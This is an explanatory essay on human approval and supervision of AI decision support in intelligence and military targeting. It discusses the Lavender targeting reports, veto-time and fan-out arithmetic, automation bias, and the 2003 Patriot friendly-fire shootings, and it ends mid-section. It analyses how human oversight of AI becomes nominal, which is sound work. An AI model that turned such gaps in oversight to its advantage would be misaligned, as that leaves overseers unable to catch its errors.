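# Human-Centred Design and Human-in-the-Loop Control in AI Decision Support for Security Agencies

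## Where AI advice enters security decisions

AI decision support is software that filters, ranks, summarises or recommends, and leaves a person or an organisation to act on the result. Intelligence services use it to find the few messages or images that matter in a very large collection and, more recently, to draft assessments. Armed forces use it to locate possible targets and compare plans. Agencies that adopt such tools usually say that people will stay in charge. This can mean that a person approves each decision, that a person supervises and can step in, or that the agency has built the whole system around how people make judgements. An agency can do one of these without doing the others.

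AI tools are entering a process that long predates them, which manuals describe as a cycle. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) condenses different agencies' versions of this cycle into six steps. Decision-makers set priorities, collectors gather material, specialists process it into usable form, analysts assess it, the service distributes the finished product, and the decision-makers' reactions shape the next round. Dividing the middle of the cycle more finely, and extending it past the finished report to the decision and the act, helps show where AI advice can change what someone does. Agencies keep most uses of AI advice secret, so the public examples come largely from officials who are promoting the tools.

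### One item, from collection to action

Suppose that a satellite photographs a depot, and that the picture shows a long vehicle under netting which may be a mobile missile launcher.

Selection can begin on the satellite itself. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, 2026), which runs American spy satellites, described AI that gives spacecraft on-board processing and real-time recognition. It also described AI that simplifies tasking, the work of telling satellites where to look. The office has added more than 200 satellites in recent years and expects that growth to exceed what human operators can manage.

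On the ground, the photograph is one of far more than the staff can open. Whether anyone looks at it depends on triage, which means sorting a mass of data so that people see only the part judged most relevant. Labelling makes it possible to triage imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) handles imagery and maps for the United States. Its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress that its analysts triage faster by using computer vision to detect objects automatically. Some of that software belongs to Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017. Maven has generated millions of data labels, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

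An intercepted telephone call about the same depot goes through transcription and translation. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists language translation among the areas covered by the CIA's 300 AI projects in 2025. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. An analyst who sees a doubtful label or a clumsy translation can reject it, but nobody can contest the omission of a photograph they were never shown.

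A vehicle labelled "launcher" may be added to a ranked list of possible targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes reported military use of AI to nominate and prioritise targets. In one method, software compares data on a person's daily habits with the habits of people already under suspicion, and puts the person forward as a possible target if the match is close. The order of such a list affects which entries the user looks at first and, when time is short, whether the user looks at the lower-ranked ones at all.

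Next, somebody must turn the photograph, the call and any other evidence about the depot into a few paragraphs. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit their prose and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. He added that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, but it is unclear from this whether anyone checked it before it went out. The NGA had faced the same problem a year earlier, when its then director, Frank Whitworth,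 told Breaking Defense about a standard notice for wholly machine-generated products, meant to let commanders and the president know what they are reading and ask further questions.

A headquarters might receive an assessment that the vehicle is probably a launcher, or a recommendation on how to respond, such as to keep watching, jam the unit's communications or strike tonight. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026), the head of Britain's armed forces, spoke of AI that can suggest courses of action and announced work on automating operational planning, starting with teams of AI agents in the Permanent Joint Headquarters. Knighton also conceded that British uses of AI remain small in scale and partly experimental.

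American forces have gone further. During the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets in under two weeks. Cooper repeated the assurance in April, saying that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. These assurances concern who approves strikes, not how long each approver had or what they could see.

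The last step is the action, which may be a missile launch, an arrest, a diplomatic warning or a decision to wait. When AI provides decision support, people order the action or carry it out. AI may also help assess the damage afterwards.

### Advice, weapons and two kinds of human judgment

Blanchard and Bruun use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. An operator may watch it and may be able to override it, but it can work without one. It does not need AI either, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes decision support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions "inform human decision-making".

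An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher will attack it unless something prevents the attack, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the two need different safeguards. Designers and commanders limit an autonomous weapon's types of target, area and duration of operation, and provide a way to switch it off. For decision support, the main safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

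The same equipment can fall on either side of the boundary between advice and autonomous action, depending on its settings and orders. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Habit can also blur the boundary. An operator who accepts every recommendation supplies the human step that the definition requires, but a false identification reaches the weapon almost as directly as it would in auto-fire mode.

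"Human judgment" also covers two jobs, judging what is true and deciding what to do about it. Martin's *ai and expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. The service does the first job, and the commander or official does the second. In the depot case, the analyst may judge it 70% likely that the vehicle is a launcher. Whether 70% is enough to act on depends on who lives nearby, what the law allows and the consequences of waiting, none of which is visible in the photograph. Software that ranks targets tends to mix the two jobs, because a vehicle's rank reflects both an estimate of what it is and somebody's earlier view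 of how much such things matter.

### How the advice goes wrong

Software can get a question of fact wrong in two ways. It can flag a harmless item, such as a crane lorry that it marks as a launcher (a false positive), or it can miss a relevant one, such as a real launcher (a false negative). Many systems give each item a score and flag those that reach a set threshold. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer launchers but flags more lorries. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, someone has to decide which mistake is worse, and that is already partly a decision about what to do.

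The base rate is the share of all items that are what the system is meant to find, and it governs how far anyone should trust a flag. If 100 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers, the base rate is 0.1%. Software that finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1% of the other vehicles will produce 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about one flag in twelve points to a launcher. A stricter threshold might cut the false flags to 100 and the correct ones to 70. About two flags in five would then be correct, but the software would miss 30 launchers instead of 10.

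A single accuracy figure is a poor guide. Blanchard and Taddeo cite a 2017 study in which a neural network searched about 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites, matching the 90% accuracy of human analysts and working eighty times faster. The accuracy figure does not show how many false sites a reviewer, the person who checks a machine output before anyone uses it, would have to discard.

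### Why agencies want the tools and promise human judgment

The first argument for these tools is the volume of data. Bredenkamp expects the NGA's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Blanchard and Taddeo quote an earlier director of the agency, who estimated that examining all the imagery of the following twenty years by hand would take eight million analysts. Without machine triage, much of this material would realistically go unexamined. This is a strong argument for letting software sort and label data, but a much weaker one for letting it recommend strikes, because far fewer items reach that stage.

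The other pressure is time, which affects every stage. Knighton pointed out that Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before the Russian invasion of 2022, and suggested that Russia might have found them with the kind of AI that the United States has since used against Iran. This is conjecture, but it shows why speed matters, since the location of something that moves is of little use a week later. Knighton also said that AI in British military intelligence was cutting identification and response times from weeks to hours. As machines shorten the earlier stages, the wait for a person to read and approve takes up a larger share of the total time, and the pressure to shorten it grows.

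Agencies nonetheless promise human judgment, partly for legal reasons. In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, the ICRC insists that the humans using a system must comply with the law, and that the system cannot do so for them. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, made a similar point about intelligence work in August 2026, saying that the agency will always need a human to "double-, triple-check" what the models put out and make sure that it complies with the law (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Another reason is that AI systems make errors. Blanchard and Bruun note that these systems tend to fail on tasks or in environments they were not designed for, often in ways that users can neither predict nor easily notice. A person with other sources may catch what the software got wrong.

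Someone must also be accountable for the result. Knighton said that "humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", with human involvement in AI systems that is "context appropriate". This is a looser commitment than Cooper's, because a commander can be accountable for a system whose individual outputs no one approves, just as a ship's captain is accountable for what happens while the captain is asleep.

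### Three arrangements

In a human-in-the-loop system, no output takes effect until a person has approved it. A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. Human-centred design means building the tool, the task, the staffing and the training around how people in the job make judgements and mistakes.

Human-in-the-loop control means that a person must act before something happens, while human-on-the-loop control means that a person can stop it. Human-centred design concerns how the agency arranges the work, and it can be good or bad under either form of control. An officer who receives several hundred proposed targets in a shift, each with coordinates and an "approve" button, is in the loop but has a badly designed job. A network defender who watches an automatic system is on the loop, and the job is well designed if the alerts are clear, there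 are enough colleagues and the team has tested the off switch. The form of control and the design of the work can also change from stage to stage. A photograph of a launcher may go through on-board processing and triage without anyone's approval, then to an analyst, and then to a commander who must approve the next step.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an early public statement of the promise in 2021. The paper, *Pioneering a New National Security*, contains all three ideas without separating them. It committed the agency to "augmented intelligence", in which AI would collate information and flag significant conclusions for an analyst to review, "supporting the decision-making process rather than determining it". No action would follow automatically from predictions about individuals. The paper made an exception for cyber defence, on the ground that few analysts would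 want a firewall to wait for human confirmation before taking protective measures. Its design requirements were that users without technical training should be able to interpret margins of error, conclusions about individuals should form part of a wider body of evidence, and all staff should have the opportunity to learn how AI works.

In 2021, GCHQ described AI systems as able to tackle only very limited, tightly defined problems, and only with human support. When software flags a message, the analyst still has to work out what it means, whereas software that drafts the key judgment supplies an interpretation along with the evidence. GCHQ's wording still fits both cases because a person reviews the output, but the reviewer of a finished draft has to reconstruct the reasoning that an analyst would once have done before writing.

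## Human-in-the-loop: a person approves each decision

Under human-in-the-loop control, software may propose the vehicle at the depot as a target, but no aircraft receives an order to strike it until an officer has reviewed and accepted that specific proposal. If the officer never reviews it, there is no strike.

Human-in-the-loop control requires a human decision between each output and its effect, which excludes several people whom agencies might count. An analyst who receives a machine-written summary can ignore it, but the software sent it without waiting for the analyst's approval, perhaps to twenty other readers as well. An officer who signs a list of 200 vehicles has approved the list but may not have looked at any of the entries. Someone who decided months earlier that any vehicle scoring above 80 counts as a target has set a general rule without knowing anything about the particular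 vehicle being scored. That rule may reflect far more thought than a hurried approval, but it does not make a person decide about that vehicle before the output takes effect.

Even specialists use the term "human in the loop" loosely. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a British blog post, applies it to people who inform the training data as well as to those who make the final call. On that reading, a contractor who labelled photographs years ago is in the loop for a strike today. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a single, particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make, including some overseers whom other writers describe as on the loop. They deliberately do not require the person to be effective, because laws often put people into automated processes without making sure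 that they can do the job. Other scholars reserve the term for people with real influence on the result. The formal definition is easier to check, because it requires only that the process wait for a person's approval, whether or not that approval is worth anything.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is to move the cabin, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, a commander who approves each strike is in the loop for striking, but there may be nobody in the loop for selecting the names the commander sees.

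### What the person is there for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop seldom say what they want the human to do. The paper lists nine possible roles. The right-hand column of the table applies each role to an officer who approves targets.

| Role | Purpose | What it would ask of the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | Time, and evidence from outside the software |
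| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Practice at working without it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An understanding of how the recommendation arose |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | Attention to the individual case |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Real power over the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Presence |
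| Friction | Slow the process down | A step that nobody can skip |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Presence |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | Clear communication |

One person often fills several of these roles, but seldom equally well. An officer who spends ten minutes on every proposal and then accepts it adds friction but no correction. A commander who wants faster strikes will see that friction as a fault and may press the officer to hurry, which weakens correction too. Secrecy weakens other roles. The target of an air strike does not learn that a person considered the case, and has no chance to respond to the reasons. At most, the officer can justify the decision to superiors or to a later inquiry.

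Of the roles a person in the loop can be given, responsibility is the easiest to assign without the means to fulfil it. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so shields the people who designed or bought it. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. The display showed in very small type which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

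### The argument for approval, step by step

The usual case for approval runs as follows:

1. The machine makes mistakes.
2. A person would notice them.
3. The person has the time and the information to do so.
4. The person is free to refuse.
5. Approval therefore makes the decision safer and more legitimate.

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MIDAS, to find benefit fraud and take money from claimants' wages and tax refunds. According to an audit that Crootof and colleagues cite, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong when no human took part, and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed the case. This suggests that human review reduced errors but left the error rate very high, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others.

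Reviewers make mistakes too, so their review reduces the share of errors only if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones approves 50 wrong and 855 right, which lowers the share of errors from 10% to about 5.5%. A reviewer who rejects wrong and right recommendations at the same rate leaves the share at 10%, however many they reject. Frequent refusals may therefore only reduce the number of strikes, which has value in itself but does not make the remaining strikes more accurate.

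Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that real users tend to trust automated advice too much and to miss what it fails to flag. There is a good deal of experimental evidence for this tendency, known as automation bias. Keating contrasts these users with the person everyone imagines in the loop, Stanislav Petrov, whose case defenders of human judgment can cite. Petrov was the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch, because he correctly believed that the alarm was false.

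Former soldiers make a more thorough case for human control, sometimes from their own errors. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos authorised fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but argues that a machine should inform a lethal decision, not make it. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from intent, context and behaviour. Software compares the scene with statistical patterns, and Ramos does not believe that more data will enable it to judge the scene as soldiers do.

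Ramos makes this argument about close ground combat, where it is strongest. A platoon leader can hear the unease in a squad leader's voice. An officer at a desk who sees only a name, a score and an "approve" button has almost none of the context that makes human judgment valuable, and may have less information about the case than the software uses. The argument therefore supports human approval only if the reviewer has enough context to judge the case.

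The premise that fails most visibly is that the reviewer has enough time and information. Crootof and colleagues mention sixteen instances in which Tesla's driving software switched itself off less than a second before a crash, leaving a human formally in control but unable to do anything useful. Longer approval steps can also be too short. In Gaza, according to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for people to check each target the software produced. More time does not help much if the reviewer can look only at the material that misled the software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

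These failures seem to come from staffing and design, so an agency could address them by hiring more reviewers, sending them fewer cases and giving them the raw intelligence. But the staffing and access would then make the decision safer, and a requirement of human approval alone guarantees neither. LASR concludes that approval works well in slower, low-risk settings but cannot be the only safeguard elsewhere. Crootof and colleagues object to the assumption that joining a human to a machine combines the strengths of both. They call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination creates new errors, such as information lost at the interface and bungled handovers.

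People's freedom to refuse depends on both the rules and what happens to those who refuse. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a press account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the Gaza war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets". If the account is accurate, the need for approval was still acting as friction by limiting the bombing at that point. The exchange also shows the pressure that a junior officer who kept refusing proposals would have faced.

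Even if all the premises hold, adding a human might make a decision seem more legitimate without making it safer. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that people regarded a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Ben Daniel, who is openly hostile to the Israeli campaign and writes in the magazine that broke the Lavender story, argues that approving strikes one at a time made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions, while nobody examined the total. His objection applies wherever people approve outputs one at a time, however carefully, because a person reviewing one case is not responsible for asking how many there should be.

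The best reply is that a person can take responsibility for a decision and software cannot. Ramos did so at once, telling the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Knighton, a serving officer, likewise said that humans are accountable for decisions. But a person can honestly accept responsibility only for a decision they could have made differently.

### Four conditions of meaningful review

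Crootof and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can be legitimately responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. These correspond to the four conditions of meaningful review, in which the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different answer and have it count.

The reviewer needs enough time to judge the case at hand, including when it is a difficult one. The reviewer also needs information that could show the recommendation to be wrong, and a confidence score from the same software barely counts. Competence covers both the subject and the tool. Someone who can tell a crane lorry from a missile launcher may not know what a score of 80 means or which kinds of vehicle the software confuses. Authority means that a refusal stops the action and that refusing does not take unusual courage.

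Meeting one condition especially well does not make up for failing to meet another. An experienced analyst with a whole afternoon to review a decision cannot discover that the software misread a photograph if they cannot see the original. The conditions also depend on the type of error, because a check may be adequate for catching wrong coordinates but useless for catching a wrong identity.

### Lavender

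Lavender is Israeli intelligence officers' name for software that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a study of it in June 2026 and explained it in an interview. According to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the software gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to, or be close to, a militant group. It uses data such as phone locations, video surveillance, payments and family ties. Through a method called positive-unlabelled learning, it starts with a small number of confirmed militants and scores everyone else by how closely their data resemble the militants' data. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the people who score above it become targets.

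The person who chooses the threshold makes the largest decision in this process before any reviewer sees a name. Resembling a militant is also weaker evidence against someone than belonging to a militant group, since their phone records or movements may look like a militant's for innocent reasons. Reviewers would have to make up for that weakness when they check each name.

Abraham's (2024) report *'Lavender'*, in +972 Magazine, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with using AI to generate targets. They said that the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and were not required to check thoroughly why it had picked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source spoke of being a "rubber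 stamp" who spent about "20 seconds" checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing. The army knew that the software made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with a loose connection to militant groups or none. The army usually attacked the people marked at home, at night, with their families present.

Israeli practice used to be slower. The army previously allowed assassinations only of people it had thoroughly assessed and found to be senior operatives, according to Fortune (2024). In earlier wars, officers would discuss whether someone was a legitimate target and a legal adviser would then sign off the decision, sources told the Guardian in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. But the wish to go faster predates the war. A 2021 book, whose author Abraham identified as the commander of the Israeli intelligence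 unit 8200, described human approval of targets as part of a "human bottleneck" that a machine could remove.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim in a statement to the Guardian, saying it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to independently examine identified targets, and that its procedures required an individual assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. When a military spokesman repeated the point about the database in public, UPI (2024) found it unclear what distinction he was drawing.

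The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The statement sets out what the directives require, and the officers described what they did, so both could be true of the same unit at the same time. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also found them partly consistent, and saw the real issue as whether anyone analysed and vetted a target after the software's initial assessment and before the strike team received it. However, the two accounts directly contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant.

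Later publications have added more testimony than documentary evidence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Rehak acknowledges relying on journalists' investigations for the account of the data. The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, over three years and on condition of anonymity. They had already published some of the testimony in news reports, so the 24 interviews are not an entirely new check on the original six. One officer described hundreds of cases of hearing families go about their lives and then giving clearance to bomb.

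The firmest number comes from the army, which said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Ben Daniel puts that at more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. The figure makes short reviews plausible but does not prove them, because it does not show how many targets came from Lavender or how many people were checking. The figures of twenty seconds and 10% still depend on what anonymous officers told reporters.

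If those officers are right, the reviewers most obviously lacked time. Checking 37,000 names at twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 26 officers. At half an hour per name, the same team would need 89 days. The reported check was also the wrong one for the known fault, because confirming that a target is male catches a woman marked by mistake but not a man with no connection to a militant group. If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it in error, and checking only their sex would have left most of the men among them on the list.

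In practice, officers lacked information because they did not have to open the raw intelligence. The sources do not report that officers were unable to open it, which matters for deciding who was at fault, but an officer with twenty seconds could not have used it anyway. Their competence is harder to judge. As intelligence officers, they could presumably assess a file if they read it, but the reports do not establish how well they understood what produced the scores.

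The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out in Israel's defence that, in Abraham's own 2024 report, strikes were still subject to a collateral damage examination after a human had checked the target. This further safeguard may have stopped some strikes, but it cannot reveal that a target is not a militant. The examination weighs expected civilian deaths against the military value of killing the target, and in such cases that value is false from the start.

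The officer had formal authority, since the bombing required the officer's authorisation. The reported permission to adopt the lists wholesale weakened that authority, as did superiors' demand for more targets. An officer who refused a name would have removed that person from the list, but the threshold that had put the person there would have stayed the same for everyone else.

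## Human-on-the-loop: a person supervises and can step in

Under human-on-the-loop control, a strike goes ahead unless the supervising officer stops it, so it proceeds even when the officer is overloaded or cut off from the network. Under human-in-the-loop control, the strike would be delayed until the officer approved it.

As with approval, whether someone is on the loop depends on the task. A general who can call off a campaign is on the loop for the campaign, but not for a missile already in flight.

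### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers studied this arrangement long before "on the loop" became a military phrase. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it supervisory control. In his strict definition, one or more people intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing the effects of its actions and adjusting them. The supervisor plans the task and instructs the computer before it starts, then monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

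In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank wrote a report on undersea robots, which an operator on the surface could not easily steer movement by movement. The report set out a scale of ten levels of automation that researchers still use. The right-hand column below restates the levels in decision-support terms.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
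| 2 | Sets out all the options | Takes advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Takes advice |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still stop or correct the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | On the loop only for someone who thinks to ask |
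| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Levels 5 and 6 could have almost identical screens, with the same recommendation and the same two buttons. If nobody presses either button, a level 5 system does not act, while a level 6 system carries out the recommendation once the time to veto it runs out.

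A single number is too crude to describe most real systems. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the depot example, aiming the satellite's camera might be automated at level 7, choosing the headquarters' response at level 4, and carrying out the strike, which a pilot does, at level 1. Parasuraman and colleagues thought high automation was acceptable for gathering and analysing information if the software was reliable, but advised more moderate levels for choosing actions when a mistake would have serious consequences. Their advice does not address the problem of triage.

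### The time a veto needs

The intervention window is the time between the moment a supervisor could notice a problem and the moment the action can no longer be stopped. A veto is real only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

Suppose an air-defence system classes an approaching object as a missile and will fire in 20 seconds unless the supervisor cancels. The supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice the warning, 12 to work out what the object is, 5 to decide and 2 to press the button. That makes 23 seconds, so the system fires 3 seconds before the supervisor can cancel. An audible alarm might cut the time to notice the warning to 1 second, and a display that shows the object beside the day's flight plans might cut the time to identify it to 7. The supervisor would then cancel after 15 seconds, 5 seconds before the system was due to fire.

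Those 5 spare seconds are not enough if a second warning appears 1 second after the first. After dealing with the first, the supervisor has 6 seconds left for the second, but handling it takes 14 seconds even if an alarm has already drawn their attention to it.

Average times are also misleading. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds on average may need 30 for an object that fits no familiar pattern, and the software is most likely to have misclassified those unfamiliar objects. Testers should therefore time supervisors on confusing cases, with the usual distractions and data delays of the field.

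Military researchers accept that operators need enough time to understand incoming information and make decisions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier reviews to list this among the elements that definitions of human control have in common. They add that commanders must balance this time against the military advantage of acting. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins argues that being on the loop will "almost certainly" not allow anyone to pause, reflect and stop the machine as Petrov did. This is right for a 20-second countdown but too sweeping as a general claim, because supervisors sometimes have hours to intervene, for example when software re-tasks a satellite.

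Time is only one of the four conditions of meaningful review, so a veto can pass this test and still be worthless.

### How many systems one person can watch

Agencies want supervision partly because one person can watch several machines. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure of how many machines one person can handle, called fan-out. It is based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up.

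fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. While the first drone flies unattended, the operator can attend to four others for 30 seconds each before returning to the first.

The arithmetic holds only under generous assumptions: the drones are all alike, they need attention one at a time, and the operator works without a break and loses no time switching between them. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies the supervision of drones, and colleagues later added waiting time to the interaction time, including the time lost before operators realise that a drone needs them. If waiting adds 30 seconds per drone, the fan-out drops from five to three.

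In combat, the same cause can also affect every machine at once. If jamming confuses all five drones in the same second, the last one waits 120 seconds for help, six times the whole window in the air-defence example. Five is therefore an estimate of how many drones the operator can keep running on a quiet day, and in an emergency the operator may be able to rescue only one.

This discrepancy grows as machines improve. A drone that can fly unattended for an hour and still needs only 30 seconds of attention at a time gives a fan-out of 121. Nobody could keep track of what 121 drones are doing, and an operator who checks each one once an hour will have little idea what was normal for the one that has just gone wrong.

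### What supervising does to the supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people struggle to supervise automation. Designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

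People lose manual skills they do not use, so an operator who once controlled the plant smoothly becomes clumsy after months of watching. They also lose the up-to-date understanding of the plant that comes from controlling it, and need time to rebuild it before they can act sensibly. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more variables, the supervisor cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

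Bainbridge also noticed that the supervisors of the first automated plants had run them by hand, experience their successors would not have. Imagery analysts or air-defence officers who join after the software is in place could likewise lack experience of doing the work themselves. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because the job itself gives the operator no practice.

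Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, provided experimental evidence for the "out-of-the-loop" problem. She defined situation awareness as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment with Esin Kiris, volunteers made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions by themselves. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from working on the problem to watching the system work on it.

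The "time to understand" in the time condition therefore grows the longer a person merely watches, so an agency that measures its operators' reactions in the week after training will probably overestimate how fast they will be a year later. The effect on attitudes may matter as much. In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University that gives their own views, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect people to question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. This is a reasonable response to a system that is usually right, but it leaves the supervisor least prepared for the system's errors.

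### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them. The crew then fires, or the system fires automatically if it is in auto-fire mode.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry in 2004.

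The crew had a minute to decide whether to fire, but they could not work out in that time what they were looking at. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, since they covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also concluded that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

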